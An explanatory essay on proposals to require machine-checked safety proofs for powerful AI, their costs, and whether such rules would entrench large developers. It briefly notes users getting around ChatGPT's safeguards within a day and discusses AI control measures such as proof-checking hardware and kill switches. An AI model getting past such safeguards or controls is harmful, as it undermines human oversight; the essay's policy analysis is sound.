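# Safety-Proof Requirements for AI and the Advantage They May Give Large Developers

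## What a safety-proof requirement would ask of an AI developer

A proof requirement is a rule that an AI system may run or be sold only with a mathematical proof that it meets a stated safety standard. A computer checks the proof, and either the law or the hardware enforces the rule. Supporters want such a rule for the most powerful systems because testing can find faults but cannot show that none remain. The main economic objection is that if only the largest developers could afford the proofs, the rule would concentrate AI development in their hands. How serious this objection is depends on what a developer would have to produce and how often.

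### Formal verification

Formal verification means using a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a system satisfies a precisely stated property. For example, the property might be that a hospital drug pump never gives a patient more than 10 milligrams of a painkiller in a day. The pump's program keeps a running total of the day's doses. When the patient presses the button, the program checks whether the requested dose would bring the total above 10 milligrams. If it wouldn't, the pump delivers the full dose. If it would, the pump delivers only enough to bring the total to 10.

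The specification states precisely what the program must guarantee, which is that the day's total never exceeds 10 milligrams for any sequence of requests, however long. Testers could try a million sequences and still miss one that fails, but a proof covers every possible sequence in a few lines. The total starts at zero, which is within the limit. If the total is within the limit before a request, it is also within the limit afterwards. In the first case, the program has just confirmed that the new total is 10 or less, and in the second, the new total is exactly 10. Therefore, no sequence of requests can push the total past the limit.

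A proof checker is a small program that checks whether each line of such a proof follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule of logic. It needs no information about drugs or pumps.

Even with this proof, the patient can still get the wrong dose. A pump that never delivers anything also satisfies the specification, so somebody has to specify the right property. The proof also covers only the program's running total, not the amount the motor delivers. If the motor delivers up to 5% more than the program commands, the patient can get 10.5 milligrams while the proof remains valid. To rule that out, engineers have to include the motor's error in the world model, the mathematical description of the system's surroundings that the proof relies on. They would then lower the program's limit to about 9.5 milligrams.

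Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that a proof is a string of symbols, and that the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. With just two symbols to choose from, there are about 1.1 trillion strings of length 40. But the time needed to check a string is only proportional to its length. The paper cites a checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, that fits into 300 lines of Python and can handle any proof in the standard foundations of mathematics.

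If a prover can split the 40-symbol proof into two independent proofs of 20 symbols, the search shrinks to about 2.1 million candidates. Real provers do not search blindly through strings, but finding a proof still takes far more work than checking one. Most of the money therefore goes to the search, which the developer pays for, while a regulator or a computer chip can check the finished proof for almost nothing.

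### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Steve Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto. Their starting point is proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in a 1998 thesis. Such a program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. The recipient runs the checker and does not have to trust whoever wrote the program. Early applications were modest, such as proving that a program never confuses one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method to the most powerful AI, and they divide the work into four tasks:

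1. discover the knowledge and algorithms that the system needs;
2. write the specification;
3. write code that meets the specification;
4. prove that the code meets it.

Machine learning already does much of the first task. Humans would keep control of the second, with help from AI. AI would do most of the third and fourth, which are the hard ones, but would never write the proof checker.

For the third task, a developer would train a neural network and then turn what it had learned into conventional code, a step the paper calls controversial. The finished product would generally be that code rather than the network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. A language model might write the code directly, or researchers could extract it through mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network carries out.

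Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance from the conversion, but they offer little evidence. They mention that older methods beat neural networks at basic tasks such as low-dimensional interpolation, which is much simpler than reproducing what a large language model can do. If the conversion fails or reduces capability, the developer has to prove the required properties of the network itself or sell a weaker product.

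Hardware would then enforce the rule. Under a global industry standard, powerful chips and operating systems would run only code that came with a proof of compliance, and the specification would be stricter where the risk was greater. Nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories would come first, followed by the processors that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and their supply chains. Violations would be physically impossible, so the threat of a lawsuit would be unnecessary. The rule would also cover models that anyone can download, because users would still need a chip that could run them. The same check would apply to large companies and to university laboratories that sell nothing.

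The paper compares this requirement to drug approval. Before marketing a drug, a company must satisfy experts at an agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration that it meets safety standards, and an AI developer would likewise have to show that its system is safe before deploying it. The two processes treat evidence differently, which affects cost. Drug regulators weigh clinical trials and can judge that imperfect evidence is good enough, but a proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof, so a developer could not deploy a system whose proof was nearly complete.

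Tegmark and Omohundro accept that meeting a safety-proof requirement could be very expensive. They ask whether humanity's survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, when the world economy is, by their figure, $105 trillion a year.

Their case for requiring proof draws on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, the argument goes, a safety property that has no proof can be violated in some way, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. This is right in principle for a finite machine, because checking every state would amount to a proof. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. A system can therefore be safe and still have no proof that anyone can find, and a proof requirement would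 keep it off the market. Developers would have to be able to prove their systems safe as well as make them safe, which is the basis of the objection that the requirement may favor large developers.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A year later, a larger group that included both of them generalized the idea. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of methods with three parts. The world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

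They object that testing now depends on luck and on the testers' imagination. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before releasing it, and that users got around its safeguards within a day.

This version is more permissive because it allows the core system to be an uninterpretable neural network, as long as the verifier can establish that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification.

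Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee, and levels 1 to 3 are tests of increasing rigour. Levels 4 and 5 use fuzzing, in which a tool automatically generates inputs meant to make the system fail. Levels 6 and 7 would eventually cover every possible input if the tool ran forever, which is little comfort on any particular date. The top three levels, which they consider necessary for a strong guarantee, work as follows:

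- Level 8 adds a formula for how much the verifier has covered after a finite run, so that the developer knows how much is left.
- Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. A formal proof is the case in which that bound is zero, relative to the world model.
- Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read, understand and check.

Their general definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser and includes some guarantees that hold only in the limit of infinite computation. A legislature that wrote "guarantee" into law would have to specify the level. A rule requiring a machine-checked proof belongs at level 9 or above. Level 10 seems unnecessary for this purpose, since people who trust a few hundred lines of checker code do not have to understand the proof.

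World models are rated on a separate scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the developer uses a trained black-box simulator. At level 3, human experts fully audit models of cause and effect. Level 4 requires models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model and instead requires proof that the property holds in all possible worlds. One system can mix levels. An engineer might prove facts about a sensor at level 5, but nobody can do the same for human behaviour.

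The accuracy of the world model limits how much safety a proof can guarantee. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps of operation, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues show that the system should meet its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error of one in a thousand per step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps guarantees only about a 37% chance of safe operation. Reducing the error to one in a million raises that to 99.9%. A developer who wants a guarantee over long periods therefore has to pay for a very accurate world model.

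Specifications range from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything that humans might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3. Some useful ones are already achievable, such as a rule that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. "Never give harmful advice" is far harder to specify, because whether advice harms someone can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. This problem would be most severe for the developer of a general chatbot and might barely affect the maker of a narrow industrial controller.

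### US bills in December 2026

The main federal bills in the United States would require much less than this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. The original July version scaled a developer's duties to its size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Both bills would rely on independent organisations for verification. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara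 Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed internally or externally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

That comparison covers only the United States, and nothing in it requires formal proof. In these bills, "verification" means that somebody examines and tests the model.

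A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, comes closer to control through technical means. The bill, which Congressman Ted Lieu announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. A kill switch works on a system that is already running, whereas proof-checking hardware would stop an unproved system from starting.

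### What a developer would pay for

Under a proof requirement, the developer would face costs at different times. The table lists the main ones, with timings inferred from each item's purpose.

| Cost | What it covers | When the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A formal statement of the safety property | Once per type of use, and again if the rule changes |
| World model | A mathematical description of the system's surroundings | Once per setting, plus upkeep as the setting changes |
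| Proof | The search for a proof that the system meets the specification | Per model |
| Toolchain qualification | Official acceptance that the compilers, provers and other tools behind the safety claim are reliable | Once per version of the tools |
| Outside review | Expert judgement of the specification and the world model | Per model, and for larger updates |
| Delay | Salaries and computing bills while a finished system waits for clearance | Per model, and for any update that needs clearance |
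| Renewed proof | Repair or replacement of the proof after a change | Per update |

Who pays for the specification is partly a political choice. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally decide the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation. If a public body also translated that decision into formal logic, developers would get the most general part of the specification for free. Each developer would still need to adapt it to its own product, because the safety requirements for a car and a medical adviser have little in common.

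Even with a perfect proof checker, outside review by human reviewers is still necessary. The checker confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it cannot determine whether the assumptions are true or whether the specification leaves out something important. In the pump example, it would pass a proof that ignored the motor.

The work needed to update a proof depends on the kind of change. If the hospital raises the pump's limit from 10 to 12 milligrams, the same argument works with the new number, and the checker only has to run again. If the hospital adds a button that lets a nurse override the limit, the old proof no longer holds, and the specification probably needs rewriting too.

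AI systems would vary in the same way. Tegmark and Omohundro note that developers can often divide proof-carrying code into packages and functions with their own proofs, so changing one part need not invalidate the proofs of the others as long as that part keeps its guarantees. Retraining a neural network can alter its numerical weights throughout, and developers may have to redo from scratch any proof that depends on those weights. This would burden a company that updates its model every few weeks much more than one that releases a new version every other year.

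Developers could also choose how much to prove at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again, shut down, or switch to a safe mode. A shorter period makes each proof easier, but the developer must pay for verification more often. If the verifier instead checks every output before it takes effect, part of the cost rises with use. They also call for monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong, and for a trustworthy backup in systems that cannot simply switch off, such as a moving car.

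As of 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues considered the burden of proving even simple properties of software very high, because the work requires highly specialised labour. They expected AI to automate much of that work, and developers to spread the early costs over many systems.

Most items in the table are fixed compliance costs, meaning costs of meeting a rule that do not grow with the firm's size or sales. For example, writing a specification or finding a proof for a given model takes about the same effort whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

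### When a cost is a barrier to entry

Critics of proof requirements often say that such costs would create a barrier to entry, an obstacle that keeps firms trying to enter a market (entrants) from competing with those already established there (incumbents). Economists have disagreed since the 1950s about which obstacles count as barriers, and a proof requirement is the kind they disagree about.

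In 1956, Joe Bain defined a barrier to entry as an advantage of established sellers over potential entrants, measured by how far the established firms can keep prices above the competitive level without attracting newcomers. Under George Stigler's narrower 1968 definition, a barrier is a cost of production that a firm seeking to enter an industry must bear but firms already in the industry do not.

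Suppose compliance costs every developer $50 million a year. An incumbent with 50 million customers pays $1 per customer, while an entrant with 500,000 pays $100. On Stigler's definition there is no barrier to entry, since both firms pay the same amount. On Bain's there may well be one, because the incumbent can raise its price somewhat above its costs before the entrant finds it worthwhile to compete. But if investors will fund the entrant until it grows, or if the compliance cost is trivial compared with the cost of training a model, incumbents may gain no power over prices.

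The economists McAfee, Mialon and Williams criticized both definitions. They called Bain's circular because it builds the consequences of a barrier into its definition. They faulted Stigler's wording for suggesting that only current costs matter, when an incumbent may have paid the same cost years ago. They also described a broader category, the antitrust barrier, which is a cost that delays entry and leaves society worse off than if equally costly entry had happened immediately. A rule that applies equally to everyone can be an antitrust barrier if waiting for proofs and reviews delays useful competitors.

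A proof requirement could be a barrier to entry even under Stigler's definition, depending on the details of the law. If it applied only to systems released after a certain date, incumbents could keep selling their older models without proofs, while a newcomer would have to pay for a proof before its first sale.

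## The case that proof requirements protect the largest developers

The objection to proof requirements is partly economic and partly political. The economic claim is that a proof would cost a small developer a larger share of its money than it would cost a large one. The political claim is that large developers would notice this, support the rule and shape its details to widen the gap. Either claim could be true without the other, since a rule can ruin small firms without anyone intending it, and a large firm can lobby for a rule that ends up hurting it.

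### The proof as a share of the budget

Suppose a safety proof costs $5 million regardless of the developer's size. A developer with a $1 billion budget could easily absorb the expense, which would add 0.5% to its costs. But a developer with a $10 million budget would have to raise 50% more money before making a sale.

In practice a bigger budget usually buys a bigger system, which may be harder to prove safe. A simple formula allows for this:

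F = a·C^b

Here F is the cost of the proof and C is the development budget. The number *a* sets the general level of proof costs, and *b* sets how fast they grow with the budget. When the budget doubles, the proof cost multiplies by 2^b. Dividing both sides by C gives the proof's share of the budget:

F/C = a·C^(b−1)

If *b* is below 1, the exponent is negative, so small firms pay a larger share of their budgets than large firms do. If *b* is exactly 1, every developer pays the same share, and if *b* is above 1, large firms pay the larger share. The table keeps the cost of the large developer's proof at $5 million and varies *b*.

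| *b* | Proof cost on a $10 million budget | Share of the $10 million budget | Share of the $1 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 million | 50% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | $50,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | $5,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The top row shows the opening example. Work that depends little on the system's size, such as learning to use the tools or writing the specification for a medical adviser, pulls *b* towards zero. Interactions between components push it up. A system with 10 components has 45 pairs, and one with 100 components has 4,950. If the prover must rule out a bad interaction for every pair, and the number of components grows in proportion to the budget, *b* is close to 2. Only measured proof costs can show which effect dominates.

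Even with *b* above 1, a large developer can build a smaller system if the proof for a huge one is too expensive. A small developer that cannot afford even the cheapest acceptable proof does not have that option.

The formula also uses the same *a* for every developer. An incumbent that has built its own prover and proof library might have an *a* one third as high as an entrant's. If *b* is 1, the entrant would pay 1.5% of its budget and the incumbent 0.5%. This matters for the political half of the objection because a company with influence over the rule can raise its rivals' *a* without changing *b*.

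### Costs outside the formula

The budget share leaves out several burdens that probably hurt small firms more. One is the shortage of people who can do the work, which Dalrymple and colleagues described as highly specialised. If a law suddenly required proofs from every developer, universities could not train proof engineers fast enough, and their salaries would rise. A large company can outbid a start-up for these engineers and even hire more than it needs, which leaves fewer for everyone else.

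Delay would also hurt small developers more than large ones. A start-up with $12 million in the bank that spends $1 million a month would use up half its money during a six-month wait for a proof and an outside review. An incumbent's idle engineers would cost far more per month, but revenue from its existing products would cover their salaries. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, has attacked the idea of a federal AI agency on similar grounds. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted long lines of models waiting for approval (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). Under a proof requirement, the delay would come from finding a proof and having people review it rather than from running the checker.

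Investors would also worry that a proof might never be found. Suppose a start-up needs $10 million and has a one-in-five chance of being worth $100 million, so investors expect $20 million back on average. A $5 million proof raises the outlay to $15 million. If there is also a one-in-four chance that nobody finds a proof, the expected return falls to $15 million, and the investment is no longer worth making. An incumbent with four unrelated products faces the same odds on each, but the chance that all four proof attempts fail is only 1 in 256. That advantage mostly disappears if the products share one underlying model, because the attempts would then tend to fail together.

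Finally, young companies often change their product while they look for customers. If a proof costs $5 million and each renewal costs a tenth as much, renewing it for monthly updates costs $6 million a year, more than the first proof. Large AI companies also update their models often, but they can pay for renewals from sales, while a new company has to use its investors' money.

### Why a large firm might want the rule

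Under George Stigler's definition of a barrier to entry, a proof requirement that applied equally to everyone would often not count as one. But Stigler also gave the classic explanation of why established firms seek such rules. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, and that any industry with enough political power will use the state to control entry.

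The argument is that each large developer has more at stake than each customer. Suppose a rule raises the profits of five large developers by $200 million a year each and costs 100 million customers $15 each. The customers lose $1.5 billion and the developers gain $1 billion, so the rule does more harm than good. Yet each developer has a reason to spend millions on lobbying, while few customers will give up an afternoon to save $15. Stigler noted that small firms carry more weight in politics than their market share would suggest, which can help them obtain exemptions, so he did not expect the biggest firms to win every time.

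Under this theory, incumbents would push for the parts of a proof requirement that keep newcomers out, such as an exemption for models already on the market.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might support a rule that costs it money. Suppose an incumbent and several smaller rivals each charge $100 a year for a similar service, and a new rule adds $1 per customer to the incumbent's costs and $4 to the rivals'. If the rivals have to charge $104 to stay in business, the incumbent can charge nearly as much, so it collects almost $4 more per customer and pays only $1 more. The incumbent gains as long as its price rises by more than its average cost and it does not lose too many customers.

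A one-off proof would affect prices more slowly. It does not change what a rival spends to serve one more customer, so the rival would have no immediate reason to raise prices. Prices would rise only after some rivals had quit or would-be entrants had stayed away. Even then, they might not rise if customers could switch to foreign services or free models that the rule did not cover.

Neither theory explains why the public would go along with it. Bruce Yandle offered an answer in his 1983 essay on "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in parts of the United States campaigned to close liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained from these laws because people who wanted a drink on Sunday had to buy it from them. The Baptists made the moral case in public, and a politician could help both groups by voting for the laws.

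In a campaign for proof requirements, researchers who fear an AI catastrophe would be the Baptists, and large developers, or companies of any size that sold proof tools, could be the bootleggers. The campaigners would mainly care that a strong rule passed, while the companies would care about clauses that few campaigners read. No company seems to be acting as a bootlegger at present. Tegmark and Omohundro do not work for a large AI developer, and the large developers that have asked Congress for rules have asked for licences, tests or audits rather than proofs.

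### Who writes the specification and who owns the tools

A developer that helps to write the specification can disadvantage its rivals without meaning to. In the hospital pump example, an entrant might build a pump with a reservoir that holds only 10 milligrams, which a nurse refills every morning. This pump cannot exceed the limit between refills, so it needs no program to keep count. A specification that limits what the patient receives would admit both designs, but one that limits the program's running total would exclude the entrant's. An engineer from the incumbent might well propose the second wording simply because it describes the pump the engineer knows.

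Governments already hand some of this work to industry. Burnat and Davidson (2026) note in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* that the European Union's AI Act relies on standards bodies that vendors influence for much of its technical detail.

Constantin reported in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026) that in September 2026 the White House was weighing two plans for an AI regulator, both run by industry. Zhang Yaqi describes them in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普* (2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. One would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and is funded by their membership fees. The new regulator would test AI models before their release. The other plan, which Sacks supports, would copy the Motion Picture Association's voluntary film ratings.

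Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed the FINRA model that summer. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws that Congress passed, under a government agency's supervision. Frontier AI has no comparable federal law. A self-funded industry body that wrote safety specifications without such law would come close to the arrangement Stigler described, although neither plan involves proofs.

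Incumbents might also write a specification that is too weak. Burnat and Davidson model a vendor that chooses how open its system is to inspection and how hard it works to prevent harm. Buyers require a minimum level of openness, and the vendor offers no more than that because extra openness would cost money and expose it to penalties. It then puts in only as much safety effort as the threat of penalties makes worthwhile. In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing to prevent it. If switching vendors is hard and there are no independent audits, the vendor lowers the chance only to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero.

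Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers only for illustration, but the same logic applies to proofs. A proof would stop a developer from faking compliance with the specification, but the developer could still ignore any danger the specification omits. If incumbents kept the specification narrow, entrants would pay for a proof that gave the public little safety.

Who owns the proof tools could matter as much as how the requirement is worded. Suppose a regulator accepts proofs only from one company's prover. That company's competitors would have to license the prover or pay to get another one approved. The owner could raise its fees or delay support for a competitor's new design. It might also learn what the competitor was building.

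Proof-carrying code avoids part of this problem, because a regulator that can check the proof does not need to approve the prover. The problem remains for tools whose work the proof check does not cover, such as a compiler that translates the proved code into the instructions a chip runs. It also remains if incumbents own the only good proof libraries.

### Accusations of capture since 2023

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the agency or rules meant to restrain it. Accusations of it became common in AI after May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar appeal soon afterwards, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*.

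That June, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan responded in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), describing the lobbying for licences as a form of capture. They argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models, and that governments could not enforce it because training costs fall too fast. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard had dropped 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that anyone could train Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, for under $1 million.

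These two arguments conflict, since an unenforceable rule does not keep anybody out. Both can be true only if law-abiding start-ups give up while others ignore the law.

The following month, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made a longer argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a pen, a computer or an AI model, will never do harm. Requiring a guarantee would therefore force developers to keep their models behind a restricted service like ChatGPT. People inside the companies would still have full access, and could use it to build better models faster than anyone outside. Licensing would add to their lead, because a newcomer would need a board's permission to build anything as good as the best existing model. Howard thought such a board might become "potentially the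 most powerful group in the world". He preferred to regulate risky uses of AI and to require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure.

Others attacked the companies' motives more directly. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, used Yandle's story in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared sincere safety campaigners to the Baptists, and AI executives who would profit from a government-approved cartel to the bootleggers. That October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of attempting regulatory capture.

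Two economists, Vipra and Korinek (2023), make a more cautious version of this case in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. They warn that AI companies may lobby for rules that strengthen existing barriers to entry or create new ones, such as safety standards. They point out that compliance involves large fixed costs, which big firms can more easily afford. On this argument, established companies would find it easier to follow the rules OpenAI's researchers proposed, such as limits on the use of large amounts of computing power, whatever the researchers intended.

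By 2025 much of the criticism was aimed at Anthropic. That October, Sacks accused the company of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. LeCun made a similar accusation in November, saying the aim was to regulate open-source models out of existence.

Anthropic then asked for more when Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, called for mandatory third-party testing of models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model that failed. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further and proposed that the leading companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Altman committed OpenAI to the same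 arrangement within a day.

Sacks replied that the companies wanted to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel. Erick Erickson, a conservative radio host, quoted this reply in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) and argued that audits are fixed costs that a large company can easily absorb but a start-up cannot. He would rather make companies pay for the harm their products do, and noted that Amodei does not discuss product liability in his essay.

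Erickson is asking for a rule with *b* close to 1 in the formula, since a company that sells more would usually cause more harm and pay more for it. Burnat and Davidson also find that this kind of liability encourages safety even where inspectors can see little. This liability works poorly for the disasters that proof requirements are meant to prevent, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

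Erickson also claims that investors in Anthropic pay for much of the AI safety movement, which would make the Baptists and the bootleggers partly the same people. This overlap is weak evidence of a scheme, because people who sincerely feared AI might fund safety campaigns and also invest in the company they thought most careful.

Critics who want more regulation have also made this charge. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself. Even an Anthropic investor, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has warned that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could create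 an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026).

### From licences and audits to proofs

Almost all of these critics were objecting to licences, tests or audits. None of the arguments above is about mathematical proofs, and some apply to proofs better than others.

The argument about fixed costs carries over most easily to proof requirements. A start-up that cannot afford an audit probably cannot afford a proof, unless proofs become much cheaper than they have been.

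Howard's fear of an all-powerful licensing board applies less well to proof requirements. A board can turn down an applicant because it dislikes the company or wants to please a rival, whereas a proof checker's result doesn't depend on who the applicant is, and anyone who doubts the result can run the checker again. But people would still have to approve the specification, the world model and the tools, so a company that wanted favours would seek them from those people.

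His point about general-purpose models is harder to answer. If nobody can state precisely what a general chatbot must never do, nobody can prove that it complies. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one way around this, in which the verifier checks each output before it takes effect. A company can do this if it runs the model on its own computers, but a developer that publishes its model for download cannot make users keep the verifier on unless their chips will not run the model without it. A proof requirement could therefore favour hosted services over the downloadable models that Ng and LeCun wanted to protect, whatever the size of the developer.

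Hardware enforcement would also weaken the claim that such rules are unenforceable. If powerful chips could not run unproved code, cheap training would no longer be enough to get around the law. This makes the concern about competition more serious, because the rule would shut out small developers who might have ignored a licensing law. Howard doubted that chip controls could work, because anyone who wanted to escape them would buy from a manufacturer that left them out.

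### Whether motive matters

The simplest reply to the accusations is that a sponsor's motive does not show that a rule is bad. A company that makes seat belts gains from a law that requires them, but the belts still save lives. A rule should be judged by how much harm it prevents, what it costs, and whether another rule would prevent as much harm while keeping out fewer competitors.

Noah (2026) takes roughly this view in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. He thinks that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. If a rule's sponsor stands to gain from it, that is a good reason to read the details closely. Lawmakers should be suspicious if a developer argues that its existing models should be exempt or that its own prover should be the official one, because neither makes anybody safer.

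The critics have interests of their own. Andreessen Horowitz makes money when AI start-ups grow, and LeCun worked for a company that gave away its models. Most arguments about AI rules, on both sides, come from people with a stake in the outcome, so self-interest alone is not enough to discredit them.

Amodei responded to the charge in an August 2026 post that Kahn describes, saying that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt firms below a certain revenue or level of training spending. These exemptions count against the simplest version of the charge, that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups. But according to an analysis in Lawfare, start-ups dispute that exempting firms with under $500 million in revenue spares them the burden. Exemptions for small firms also would not stop Anthropic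 from gaining on a rival of its own size.

Kahn replies that regulated industries can still be competitive. San Francisco restaurants have to follow many rules, and big chains probably find it easier to comply, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is weak because complying with restaurant rules costs far less than a proof might, and restaurants compete mainly with others nearby. Kahn's remark about cars is more relevant. He argues that the car industry is fairly concentrated, but that regulation is not the main reason.

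The same is probably true of the most advanced AI. Vipra and Korinek find that the market for the best models tends towards natural monopoly even without a safety rule, because training costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs very little. A $5 million proof will not deter a developer that can raise $1 billion for a model. But Vipra and Korinek expect strong competition among less advanced models, where budgets are much smaller. The same proof could do real damage to that competition, so the objection is strongest for a rule that also covers systems well below the most powerful.

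### Large firms have lobbied in both directions

If safety rules protected large companies, one might expect those companies to support such rules. Some have said openly that regulation is easier on large companies. In 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg said that a larger company like his has the resources to comply with more rules, and that complying might be harder for a smaller company just getting started. Nick Gillespie recalled the remark in Reason magazine in June 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has presented the European Union's data protection law as a template for AI. Vipra and Korinek note that some analysts suspect he likes it because small firms struggle to comply.

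Yet the same companies have often fought AI rules. Vipra and Korinek report that Google, Microsoft and others lobbied the European Union to place obligations on businesses that use general-purpose models rather than on the developers. OpenAI lobbied to soften the same law in 2022 and 2023, around the time Altman was asking Congress for a licensing agency. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive models, and the governor vetoed it.

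In the most recent case, Zuckerberg objected to the proposed national AI regulator in an August 2026 call with President Trump, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). Trump placed the call. Zuckerberg argued that the regulator's appointees should share Trump's preference for light regulation, but did not ask him to drop the plan. In a public essay that month, Zuckerberg had written that delaying model releases by even a month would put America's lead over China at serious risk. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had praised the Hassabis proposal behind the plan, as Ramzanali and Lenhart report.

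This record shows that large developers do not all want strict rules. It fits a narrower version of the objection, in which each company supports rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. Erickson, for instance, says Anthropic's proposals would hurt Meta more than any other competitor, because of Meta's open models. But if a company's support for a rule and a rival's opposition to it both count as proof of capture, then lobbying cannot be evidence for or against capture.

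The theory of raising rivals' costs gives a more testable prediction. A large developer should oppose a proof requirement while proofs would delay its releases, and begin to favour one once proofs have become cheap for it but not for its competitors.

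## The case that proof costs can be shared and automated

Proofs might become cheap for everyone, in which case a proof requirement would give large developers little advantage. Some people expect this because they think developers can share much of the work and AI can do much of the rest. Lawmakers could also pass the rule now and have it take effect only once costs have fallen.

### Spreading the cost over many systems

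Dalrymple and colleagues compare proofs with safety tests. Thorough testing is expensive, and a developer presumably has to pay for it again with every new system, which gives it a reason to test less thoroughly. Once researchers have written good specifications and built verification methods that work at scale, developers could probably verify each new system at a much lower marginal cost. Dalrymple and colleagues claim this only for some versions of guaranteed safe AI.

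Suppose the groundwork costs *S*, each proof that builds on it costs *m*, and *n* systems use it. The average cost per system is:

S/n + m

If the groundwork costs $200 million, each proof costs $1 million and testing each system costs $5 million, proofs become cheaper than testing after 50 systems. With 200 systems, the average cost per proof, including the groundwork, falls to $2 million.

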